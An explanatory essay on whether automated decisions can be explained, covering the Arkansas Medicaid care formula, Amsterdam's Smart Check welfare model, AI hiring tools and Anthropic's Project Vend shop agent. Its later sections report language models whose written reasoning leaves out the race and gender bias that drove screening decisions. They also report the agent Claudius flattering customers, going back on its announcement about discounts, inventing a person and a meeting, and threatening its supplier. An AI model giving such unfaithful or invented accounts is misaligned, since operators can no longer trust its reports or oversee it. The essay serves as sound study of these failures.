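In May 2016 the department found that 47% of the people on the programme, or about 4,000, had lost hours, but it gave no figures for the size of the cuts. Most of the hundred or so people who went to Legal Aid had been getting at least 40 hours a week and had lost between 20% and 60% of them. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours to 32. These cases are probably not typical, because people with large cuts are more likely to look for a lawyer. Still, the people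 who needed the most help seem to have been among those who lost the most. Nurses had been able to give disabled people under 65 as many as 56 hours, but by November 2016 the formula had put only 158 people in the group that got 46. The highest group got 81 hours, and as of that September nobody had qualified for it.

A nurse who cut someone's hours in 2015 could give a reason, even if it was a bad one, but in 2016, De Liban recalled, nurses said the computer had done it. They did not know how the formula worked. According to Legal Aid's handout, the head of the department's aging services and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the formula, could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could.

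People found it difficult to appeal decisions when they weren't given a reason to argue against. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage before the first court ruling, nine won, most of them Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural points.

### The errors that came out in court

Ethel Jacobs was 90 and bedridden, with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. The formula cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35, and she sued with Legal Aid's help. At the trial in October 2016, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had developed the formula, whether he could work out her group from her assessment. Fries said he could, given a little time. His answer differed from the software's, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted a mistake. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that the software had put Jacobs in a less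 severe category than the correct one.

The company that the department hired to turn the formula into software had used a version that left out diabetes. Fries later estimated that the omission had disadvantaged about 19% of the people on the programme. He did not call it an error, because New York used the same version and he thought the choice between the two versions was close. But the company did make a clear error in coding cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

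Some officials suggested in emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object, though a colleague argued for compensating them. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software fault that the department itself had missed.

The formula was easier to understand than a neural network. Its inventor could apply it to a patient during a court hearing, and any employee with some training could probably have learned to do the same. It was opaque because of how the department had divided up the work. Researchers wrote the formula, a contractor programmed it and nurses typed in the answers, but nobody in the department had the job of understanding the whole. The department also admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set each group's hours. Fries could explain why Jacobs belonged in a particular group, but nobody, including Fries, could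 check why that group got the hours it did.

### What the judges decided and what came next

The federal judge, D. P. Marshall, ruled for Jacobs because the state had not given her proper notice. He did not rule against the formula. He had declined to block the assessment tool in July 2016, and in November he rejected the claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards for its decisions, according to the judgment in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016). Marshall ordered the department to restore Jacobs's hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for changing them. His order covered only Jacobs, but the department promised to fix its notices for everyone, and later sent people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment. People would still have needed the flowchart to know which change had reduced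 their hours.

In a second lawsuit, in state court, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled in May 2018 that the department had adopted the formula without telling the public about the nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using it for anyone until it adopted the rule properly. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that De Liban wanted to go back to having nurses decide in the meantime, but a federal official told the state that this was not allowed. In December 2018 the newspaper's *Agencies late to get Medicaid proposals*, an article about the state's plans to scrap the formula, still described it as the current method.

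The replacement, due to start in January 2019, added up the minutes of help a person needed with each task. It also capped the yearly cost of care at $30,000, $20,000 or $5,000, depending on how much help the person needed with moving, eating and using the toilet. An assessor can explain a sum of minutes much more easily than a flowchart with 23 endpoints, but the simpler method did not guarantee anyone a hearing. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from De Liban's later organisation, TechTonic Justice, reports that the new system classed 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, and that many lost it before they could appeal. They sued as well, and in 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

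Other states are still adopting interRAI's tools. *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (KFF Health News, September 2026) summarised an NBC News report that nearly 900 Nebraskans with developmental disabilities had lost funding after their state adopted an interRAI tool.

### Amsterdam chooses a model it can read

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software to screen applications for welfare benefits. Caseworkers look over every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Amsterdam wanted the software to do this first review so that the city could investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it investigated.

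An algorithm had helped the Dutch national government wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam therefore chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a machine-learning model that keeps the effect of each factor separate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, drawing on model versions and data that the city released to journalists. Smart Check used 15 factors, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out substitutes for them, such as postcodes.

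An explainable boosting machine learns a curve for each factor. To score an applicant, it reads one value off each curve and adds them up:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15})$$

Here each *x* is the applicant's value for one factor, each *f* is the curve for that factor, β<sub>0</sub> is a starting value and *p* is the risk score, between 0 and 1. Training begins with flat curves. The program fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using one factor alone, and adds a fraction of the result to that factor's curve. It does the same for each of the other factors in turn, then repeats the whole cycle many times. In XGBoost, the comparison program in the kidney study, each tree can mix several factors, so nobody can separate the total into one curve per factor.

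Smart Check flagged applicants with a score above 0.56. The contributions below are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −0.30 |
| Addresses on file | 4 | +0.45 |
| Assets | €6,000 | +0.35 |
| Previous benefits | yes | −0.10 |
| The other twelve | | 0.00 |
| **Total** | | **0.40** |

A total of 0.40 gives a score of 0.60, so the model flags the application. If two addresses contribute only 0.05, an otherwise identical applicant with two addresses has a total of 0 and a score of 0.50, and passes. Unlike the lender's score, with its bonus for having both a steady job and a clean record, this one has no interactions between factors, so changing one factor leaves the other contributions alone. (Builders can add terms for pairs of factors, which brings some of the difficulty back.)

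The curves only show patterns in the training data, which came from 3,400 earlier investigations. If investigators had often found fault with people who moved house a lot, the curve for addresses would rise, whether those people had made more mistakes or had been investigated more strictly. The city admitted that its labels for these cases depended partly on subjective judgement.

### What the caseworkers saw

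According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the model labelled each application as worth investigating or not, and staff could see which data had led to the label. An enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated and gave an opinion, and a third made the final decision. Staff could also refer an application for investigation if the model hadn't flagged it. They were trained to use the model's information and had written instructions not to trust it too much. The entry doesn't specify whether they saw how much each factor contributed to the label or only which factors contributed.

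This is far more information than Arkansas gave its nurses. But an employee could not tell from the 15 contributions for one application whether the model made more mistakes about women than about men. The city needed data on many applicants to find that out.

### Four measures of bias

Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation, investigated Smart Check with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. It published figures for the first version of the model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A flag counts as wrong if the application did not deserve investigation.

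| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not deserve investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

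That choice had a drawback, because the second row is the first multiplied by the fourth. If the city had brought the second row to 15% for both groups without changing how many people the model flagged, 43% of the flags on Dutch applicants would have been wrong, compared with 28% of those on non-Dutch applicants. The gap in the fourth row would have grown from 6 percentage points to 15.

The city discovered the bias before the model affected any applicants, by running it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and having experts re-examine the ones it flagged. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals.

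### Reweighting the past

To correct the bias by nationality, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 40 of every 100 Western applicants in the data deserved investigation, and 60 of every 100 non-Western applicants. The city could count each of those 40 Western applicants as 1.25 cases and each of the other 60 as 0.83, then swap the two weights for non-Western applicants. Both groups would then appear to deserve investigation half the time. These numbers are invented, but the city moved its weights in these directions.

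Nationality was not among the 15 factors, so reweighting could work only by changing the curves for those factors. For example, if non-Western applicants tended to have more addresses on file, the curve for number of addresses might become flatter, and the scores of Dutch applicants who had moved often would change too.

On the old applications, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same chance of a wrong flag, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. As expected from the arithmetic, the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents who did not deserve investigation had already been more likely to be flagged than other applicants who did not deserve it, and reweighting widened the difference. The city had not checked for bias against parents, and Lighthouse Reports found it only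 afterwards.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The bias also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

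The two published accounts of the pilot differ on how the city compared the model with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' check. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city was comparing the model with caseworkers' earlier results on different applicants, which is weaker evidence.

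The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If only 7% of new applications deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 would mean roughly a 9% chance that an application did (odds of 56 to 44, multiplied by 7 to 93). An employee who could read every curve might still have taken that score to mean "more likely than not". Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city could easily have fixed the problem by raising the threshold.

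Nobody has properly explained why the bias reversed. Reweighting may have overcorrected for a new set of applicants. Chance may also have contributed, since 1,600 applications would include few wrong flags for each group.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. Its manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted to keep testing for about another year but conceded that the city could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

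### What reading the model could settle

Before the pilot, Amsterdam's staff knew which facts counted, how much each added to a score and what would have changed the result. The department in Arkansas could not answer those questions even when a patient's lawyer asked them in court. Outsiders could also check Amsterdam's model, and the journalists made up an applicant to see how it would score them. If someone in Arkansas had worked through a few dozen assessments by hand in 2015, including some for people with cerebral palsy, the department would probably have found the coding fault before anybody lost care.

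Amsterdam made its most valuable discovery, the model's bias against migrants, by running the model on old applications and having people check the results, rather than by reading the curves. It could have done this just as well with a model nobody could read. The curves alone could not reveal the bias because they don't show which groups tend to have several addresses or few assets. The city also could not learn from them whether the old investigations had been fair or whether next year's applicants would resemble last year's. Readability probably made the model easier to discuss and repair, but the city still needed a trial to learn whether the model worked.

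Some objections did not depend on how the model worked. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, asked the city to drop the project in March 2022, a year before the pilot. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everybody was disproportionate. The city, which had already removed some factors at the council's request, went ahead anyway. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that explanations of a model's workings tend to empower experts more than the public, and that governments should instead justify the whole system by standards that citizens have settled politically. The Amsterdam case supports her, since the council understood the proposal well enough to reject it without seeing any of the model's curves. But in Arkansas people first needed the kind of explanation she finds insufficient, because Jacobs could not have shown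 that the software had put her in the wrong group without someone who could follow the formula.

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this also meant choosing a biased process. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

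## Hiring software: what recruiters are shown and what drives the score

Amsterdam's staff could see which data had led Smart Check to flag an application. Recruiters who use screening software often see only a score or a label, perhaps with a few sentences of reasons. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 found that those reasons may not explain the score and may leave out what changed the decision.

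### One application, step by step

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides screening into five stages: parsing, representation, scoring, shortlisting and a final decision by a person. Suppose a lawyer sends a CV to a charity that screens applicants this way.

When the software parses a CV, it extracts facts such as employers, dates and skills and puts them in fixed fields. This is still difficult because CV layouts vary so much. A recruiter can spot a missed job by comparing the fields with the CV, but the charity bought the software to avoid reading every CV.

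Representation turns the CV and the job advertisement into lists of numbers that the software can compare. In the simplest version, each number counts how often a word appears, usually with extra weight for rarer words. The software may then measure the match by *cosine similarity*:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists. The result is 1 if the words appear in the same proportions in both documents, and 0 if they have no words in common. The invented example below counts only three words and gives them equal weight.

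| | "privacy" | "litigation" | "policy" | Similarity to advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| CV that copies the advertisement | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| CV in the lawyer's own words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.87 |
| CV that has "data protection" instead of "privacy" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.41 |

A recruiter who saw these counts could explain every score and predict how adding a word would change it. But the method is unfair to the last applicant, who may be the best privacy lawyer of the three. Newer systems use learned numbers that place "data protection" close to "privacy", but a person can't look up what any one of them means. In other systems, a language model reads both documents and produces the score directly.

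A recruiter may first see the software's assessment of an applicant as a single word. The US company Workday sells a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application and compares them. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the feature reports the result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". A recruiter can't tell from the word "fair" alone whether the applicant narrowly missed "good".

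Shortlisting makes the decision even harder to understand, because an applicant's rank depends on the other applicants. Suppose the lawyer scores 7.1 and the charity interviews the top ten. The lawyer is eighth on Monday, but on Tuesday three people with higher scores apply, and the lawyer drops to eleventh and misses the interview, even though the CV and score haven't changed. To explain this fully, the charity would have to describe the other applicants, whose details it probably can't share. It could tell the lawyer that another year of experience would have been enough, but that would be true only for this group of applicants.

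The recruiter makes the final decision, but a recruiter who opens only the top ten applications has let the software reject everyone else. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found a tension between saving time and keeping people meaningfully involved, especially when employers turned candidates down. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, most of the privacy notices it reviewed were too vague to tell candidates how employers were using their information.

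### Identical CVs with different scores

In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International signed up as an employer for free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. It published the results in July in *Humanless Resources* and the detailed method in its *Technical Annex* (2026).

The group used its own old job descriptions to create ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members, one for each role, each wrote a plain CV with their real education and work experience and sent a copy to each of their ten listings. Each also gave ChatGPT their past jobs and the full text of the listing, asked it for a CV, and sent out ten copies of the result. The group also tested Talenteria's AI interviewer in 16 sessions, repeating the same scripted answers.

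| Identical applications | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Talenteria, legal officer, plain CV | 5.5 out of 10 | 7.23 out of 10 |
| Talenteria, technologist, plain CV | 1.9 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 |
| Talenteria, technologist, ChatGPT CV | 4.4 out of 10 | 4.57 out of 10 |
| Manatal, technologist, ChatGPT CV | 55% | 78% |
| Talenteria, legal officer, AI interview | 4.9 out of 10 | 6.0 out of 10 |

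Manatal was steadier with the plain technologist CV and gave eight of the ten copies 28%.

A recruiter can tell Talenteria to reject everyone below a certain score. With a threshold of 6, the same legal officer would have passed in some attempts and failed in others. When Privacy International set that threshold for new listings, the software also applied it inconsistently. All the technologists scored below 6, but the software rejected only two. Both had scored 2.83, as had others it didn't reject. It also left three legal officers unsorted, including one who had scored 7.

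Nothing in the CV can explain why one copy scored 5.5 and another 7.23. The cause may be chance, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. Randomness also makes it harder to learn about the system by changing one fact and looking at the new score, the method that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. If a recruiter adds a qualification to a CV and the score rises by a point, the rise may be luck. The recruiter would have to run both versions many times and compare the averages.

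Both platforms gave written reasons, but these didn't explain the scores. Talenteria gave one candidate 7 out of 10, and its summary noted that the candidate had less than three years of relevant experience, when a higher score required seven, and "lacks depth in human rights and legal advocacy". A recruiter could check those statements against the CV and still not know why the score was 7 rather than 5. On Manatal, the legal officer's score rose from 60% to 70% when the group added a requirement for at least one of six languages, although the CV listed no languages. The software may have given credit for English because the CV was in English, but it didn't explain the increase.

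Talenteria showed a much clearer reason for one of its worst judgements. Recruiters can set "knockout" questions, which disqualify candidates who answer them badly. The technologists had to name the programming languages they knew, and they named three of the five on the recruiter's list and some others. The software gave them one star out of four and "No match". The explanation was that Java and C# were missing and that some of the languages they named were not on the list. A recruiter with some technical knowledge could read that explanation and overrule the rating.

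The ChatGPT CVs scored higher than the plain ones on both platforms, even though they contained unfilled blanks such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". For the technologist on Talenteria, the lowest ChatGPT score was 1.1 points above the highest plain one. The software may favour AI writing, or it may have rewarded words that matched the job description, since the plain CVs were bare lists and ChatGPT could reuse phrases from the description. Privacy International could have separated the two explanations by also testing a CV that a person had tailored to the job.

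Talenteria (2026) gave the same explanation in its reply to the group. It accepted that scores may vary somewhat but pointed out that human reviewers also disagree about the same CV. That is a fair point, since Privacy International did not test human reviewers for comparison. The company added that it had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 models to GPT-5 models, begun drawing scoring criteria from each job description, and allowed recruiters to replace the AI's score with their own. Manatal, which had described its AI features as a beta version, did not reply.

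Talenteria also disclosed that it releases a new version about once a month and that some customers choose which OpenAI model to use. A recruiter who has learned from experience what a score of 7 usually means may therefore have to relearn it after the next update.

### A cause that the stated reasons left out

A language model's reasons for a screening decision can sound sensible without reflecting what drove the decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed this by giving models real CVs from information technology and asking whether to interview each candidate. They changed the names so that the same CV seemed to come from a Black or a White candidate, or from a man or a woman. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. In this simple set-up, the instructions kept interview rates nearly equal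 across groups.

Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small, an open model. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same when they removed those statements.

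When the commercial models had to reason before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test a model, find no bias, and then introduce bias by adding a line about high standards to the prompt.

The models' reasoning text showed no sign of the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case where a model mentioned race or gender. They then looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Some of those decisions may have changed by chance, as Talenteria's scores seem to have done, but chance would not produce a gap of 10 or 11 points in favour of the same groups.

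A recruiter reading one of these explanations would have had no reason to doubt it, because the candidate did lack the skill mentioned. Someone could detect the problem only by comparing the decision with the one for the same CV under another name. Employers rarely have two CVs that differ only in the name unless they create them.

### Editing the model's internal numbers

Instructions had failed to remove the bias reliably, so Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race and gender inside the model. They assumed, as Schut and colleagues did for chess concepts, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal numbers. To find the direction for race, they averaged those numbers over texts about White people and over texts about Black people, and took the difference. After some rescaling, this gave a direction *u* of length 1. They also calculated *b*, the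 midpoint between the two groups along that direction. Whenever the model processes a CV, the edit replaces its internal numbers *v* with

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

The product *v* · *u* measures how far the numbers point in the direction for race. If the two groups average 3 and 1, for example, then *b* is 2. CVs that measure 2.8 and 1.1 will both measure 2 after the edit, with no change in any other direction. The researchers did this for both race and gender at every layer of the model.

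The edit reduced the gaps in all four open models tested, usually to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also slightly lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge exam, by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

In another test, the researchers removed names from the CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Colleges differ in many ways besides race, so this gap alone would be weak evidence that race affected the scores. But the edit for race, which the researchers had built from a separate set of made-up cases, also reduced the gap. Race was therefore probably part of the cause, and an employer can't rely on deleting names to remove its influence.

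Few employers could make this edit themselves, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which OpenAI does not give to customers such as Talenteria. Karvonen and Marks tested models that are now old, and most of their tests did not include detailed job descriptions, so their results cannot be used to estimate how large the gaps are in products on sale today.

### Who can answer which questions

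People other than recruiters also need to understand hiring decisions. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) studied a municipality considering an AI tool for recruitment. The tool interviews candidates by text chat, scores their answers without using their CVs, and ranks the candidates. The researchers interviewed the municipality's staff and the vendor for more than ten hours and mapped where information went. They then judged which questions each person could answer. A question counted as answerable if the necessary information existed and the person could get it, whether or not they would understand it.

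Before AI, a recruiter and the hiring manager each scored the CVs and then met to draw up a shortlist. The table compares this with one option for using the tool, in which its scores would replace theirs but they would still meet.

| Who asks | Question | Before AI | With AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | What criteria was I assessed against? | Partly | Partly |
| Candidate | How did those criteria affect my result? | Yes, through someone else | Partly |
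| Hiring manager | Does this candidate meet the requirements? | Yes | Yes |
| Hiring manager | Can I justify this candidate over the others? | Yes | Partly |
| Hiring manager | Can I take responsibility for this decision? | Yes | Partly |
| Appeals assessor | What was the decision based on? | Yes, through someone else | Partly |
| Appeals assessor | Was the correct procedure followed? | No | Partly |

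Hiring managers would be less able to justify a choice because they would no longer have scored the candidates themselves. They would come to the meeting without their own opinion to compare with the ranking. The appeals assessor, however, would find it easier to check the procedure because the software would keep records, whereas the old meetings left little except personal notes.

Under a more ambitious option, the software would also choose the shortlist, and no person would see the candidates below the cut-off. Brännström and colleagues concluded that the hiring manager could not take responsibility for those rejections. If the municipality used the tool only to collect applications and check strict requirements, all the answers in the table would be the same as before AI.

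The study also found that the vendor sent some candidates' answers to outside people for scoring, and the recruiter's screen did not show which ones. Who or what scored the answers affects what a score means, because the software scores each answer separately while a person may be influenced by earlier answers. In an example from the study, a candidate gives two hostile answers followed by 16 very good ones and gets low marks for all 18. An appeals assessor could see that something was wrong but could not find out whether a person or the software had given the marks.

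After the assessment, the vendor had to disclose which candidates had been scored by people, and the municipality started recording its informal decisions. Both changes made several questions easier to answer without anyone having to explain a neural network. The ratings are the researchers' judgements about a single municipality that had not yet started using the tool. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that the municipality paid for the assessment.

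### What an employer would need to be told

An employer that buys a system like Talenteria's depends on at least two other companies, the vendor and the developer of the language model. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turned the EU AI Act's requirements into questions for vendors to answer about their recruitment systems. Among other things, vendors must document how the system works, keep records and help employers interpret its output. But a vendor that uses another company's model may not be able to get the information it needs to do this. The employer then struggles to supervise the system, and candidates are affected by decisions that none of the companies involved can fully explain.

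According to Technology's Legal Edge's *AI in recruitment* (2026), the ICO's audits found that some vendors also try to pass their responsibilities on to employers, often through vague or incomplete contracts. The regulator also expects vendors to consider that using more data about each candidate may make a system more accurate but harder to explain.

The tests described above suggest that an employer should ask which model produces the scores, when that model changes, how much the score for an identical CV varies, and whether people do any of the scoring. It should also ask for the results of bias tests that used its own prompts and settings, since Karvonen and Marks found that one added instruction could bring a gap back.

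Employers also need some idea of what counts towards a score. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* suggests rating the importance of each input as high, medium or low. If the inputs are too hard to describe, it suggests publishing examples of similar cases with different results. The recommendations are for gig-work platforms, but a recruiter could use the same information. Examples of similar cases might have revealed the effect of a candidate's name, which the models' written reasons did not.

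### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over hiring software shows how little applicants can learn from a rejection. Derek Mobley alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 without getting one. He sued Workday in the federal court for northern California, alleging that its AI discriminates by race, age and disability. The court has not yet decided whether it does.

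In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday argued that its software does not recommend or screen out anyone. Lin replied that the company's own description of Candidate Skills Match seemed to contradict this, and that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. She explained that the central question is whether the system puts older applicants at a disadvantage, however much weight each employer gives its results. The claim is therefore about the software's overall strategy, which could disadvantage older people even if an employer had a good reason for each rejection.

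The case has also shown that "Workday's AI" is several products. The trade publication HR Dive reported that Workday tried to keep HiredScore out of the case, arguing that HiredScore's two AI features, Spotlight and Fetch, were separate from Candidate Skills Match. Lin still ordered the company to list the customers that had turned on AI features. In June 2026, a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

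The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide groups of applicants on claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse and to break up the existing group for age discrimination claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Spotlight measures how well an application matches a job opening, and Fetch finds past applicants who may suit a new one. Workday says that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them.

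Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. This may be true, but the applicants had no way of knowing. They described the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. Workday presents this as evidence in its favour, but similar experiences of rejection do not show whether the software changed anyone's chances. Showing that would require comparing the results of similar applicants with and without the software and, for the age claim, knowing their ages. Workday says that the data it handed over does not include ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on what caused the rejections.

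Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

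## Language-model agents that buy, sell and assign work

Hiring software usually produces a score or ranking for the employer to act on. A language-model *agent* can act on its own output through tools its operator has connected, such as e-mail, a web browser or a payment card. In 2025 and 2026, such agents ran small shops, setting prices, ordering stock and drawing up staff schedules. Their operators get a far fuller record than recruiters get from hiring software, because the agent writes its messages and orders, and often its reasons, in ordinary English. But operators who can read every entry may still be unable to explain what the agent did over several weeks.

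### The loop and its log

The operator describes a goal and a set of tools in plain language. The model reads this description, writes out its reasoning and then writes a request to use one of the tools. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model reads the updated text and writes its next step. The loop repeats until the agent finishes the task or, if the agent is running a shop, until somebody switches it off. The entries below are invented.

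| Entry in the log | Example | Who or what wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make a profit from the office fridge | The operator |
| Reasoning text | Cola sells well and is nearly out, so reorder | The model |
| Action | Order 24 cans at $0.80 each | The model |
| Result | Order confirmed, delivery on Thursday | The supplier's system |
| Note for later | Cola arrives Thursday, keep the price at $1.50 | The model |

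The log leaves out the calculation inside the neural network that turned the earlier text into the next step. It also contains more than the model can use. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and the history of a busy shop soon exceeds that limit, so the agent keeps notes and looks things up in them. To explain what an agent did on day 40, an operator has to know which parts of the first 39 days were in the window at the time. A rule the agent wrote on day 5 may be in the log but have no effect on day 40.

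### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the products, set the prices and decided when to reorder. It could search the web, keep notes and chat with customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It could also e-mail Andon Labs' staff, who restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

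The shop lost money, and the steepest fall in its value came from metal cubes. An employee had light-heartedly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid. Most of these steps look sensible in isolation: customers asked for a product, so Claudius stocked it, and they wanted a price, so it quickly gave them one.

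The discounts followed the same pattern. Claudius handed out codes to people who asked for them on Slack, and let others use the codes to bring down prices it had already quoted. Shops often give a keen customer a discount. But Claudius offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of its customers, as one of them pointed out. If they had all used the offer, the shop would have received on average

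$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.75 = 0.7525$$

of its list prices, and would have needed to set those prices about 33% above cost to break even. A drink bought for $2 and priced at $2.50 would have lost about 12 cents on average. A manager who checked one discounted sale against the cost of the drink could have seen the loss, but a shop can afford a few such sales. To see how much the discount mattered, the manager also had to know that almost every customer qualified for it.

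Claudius called the employee's remark "an excellent point". After more discussion, it announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A manager who relied on the announcement would have wrongly predicted that the discount codes would end.

Other mistakes were easier to spot. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sells for $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even after a customer mentioned that the staff fridge beside it had the same drink for free. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

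### What the staff could explain

Anthropic suggested that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree to requests. This would explain the strategy, because one tendency would account for the discounts, the free items and the hasty quotes. An operator could also use it to predict that the next customer who pushes for a bargain will probably get one. However, it doesn't explain why Claude didn't order the Irn-Bru, since an agent that always gave way to customers would have done so. Anthropic also blamed poor tools and a weak memory, and it isn't possible to tell from the log how much each cause contributed.

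Anthropic still does not understand what triggered one episode or how the agent recovered from it, even though it had the agent's messages and notes. On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, though no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned at the meeting that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave staff this explanation and went back to normal.

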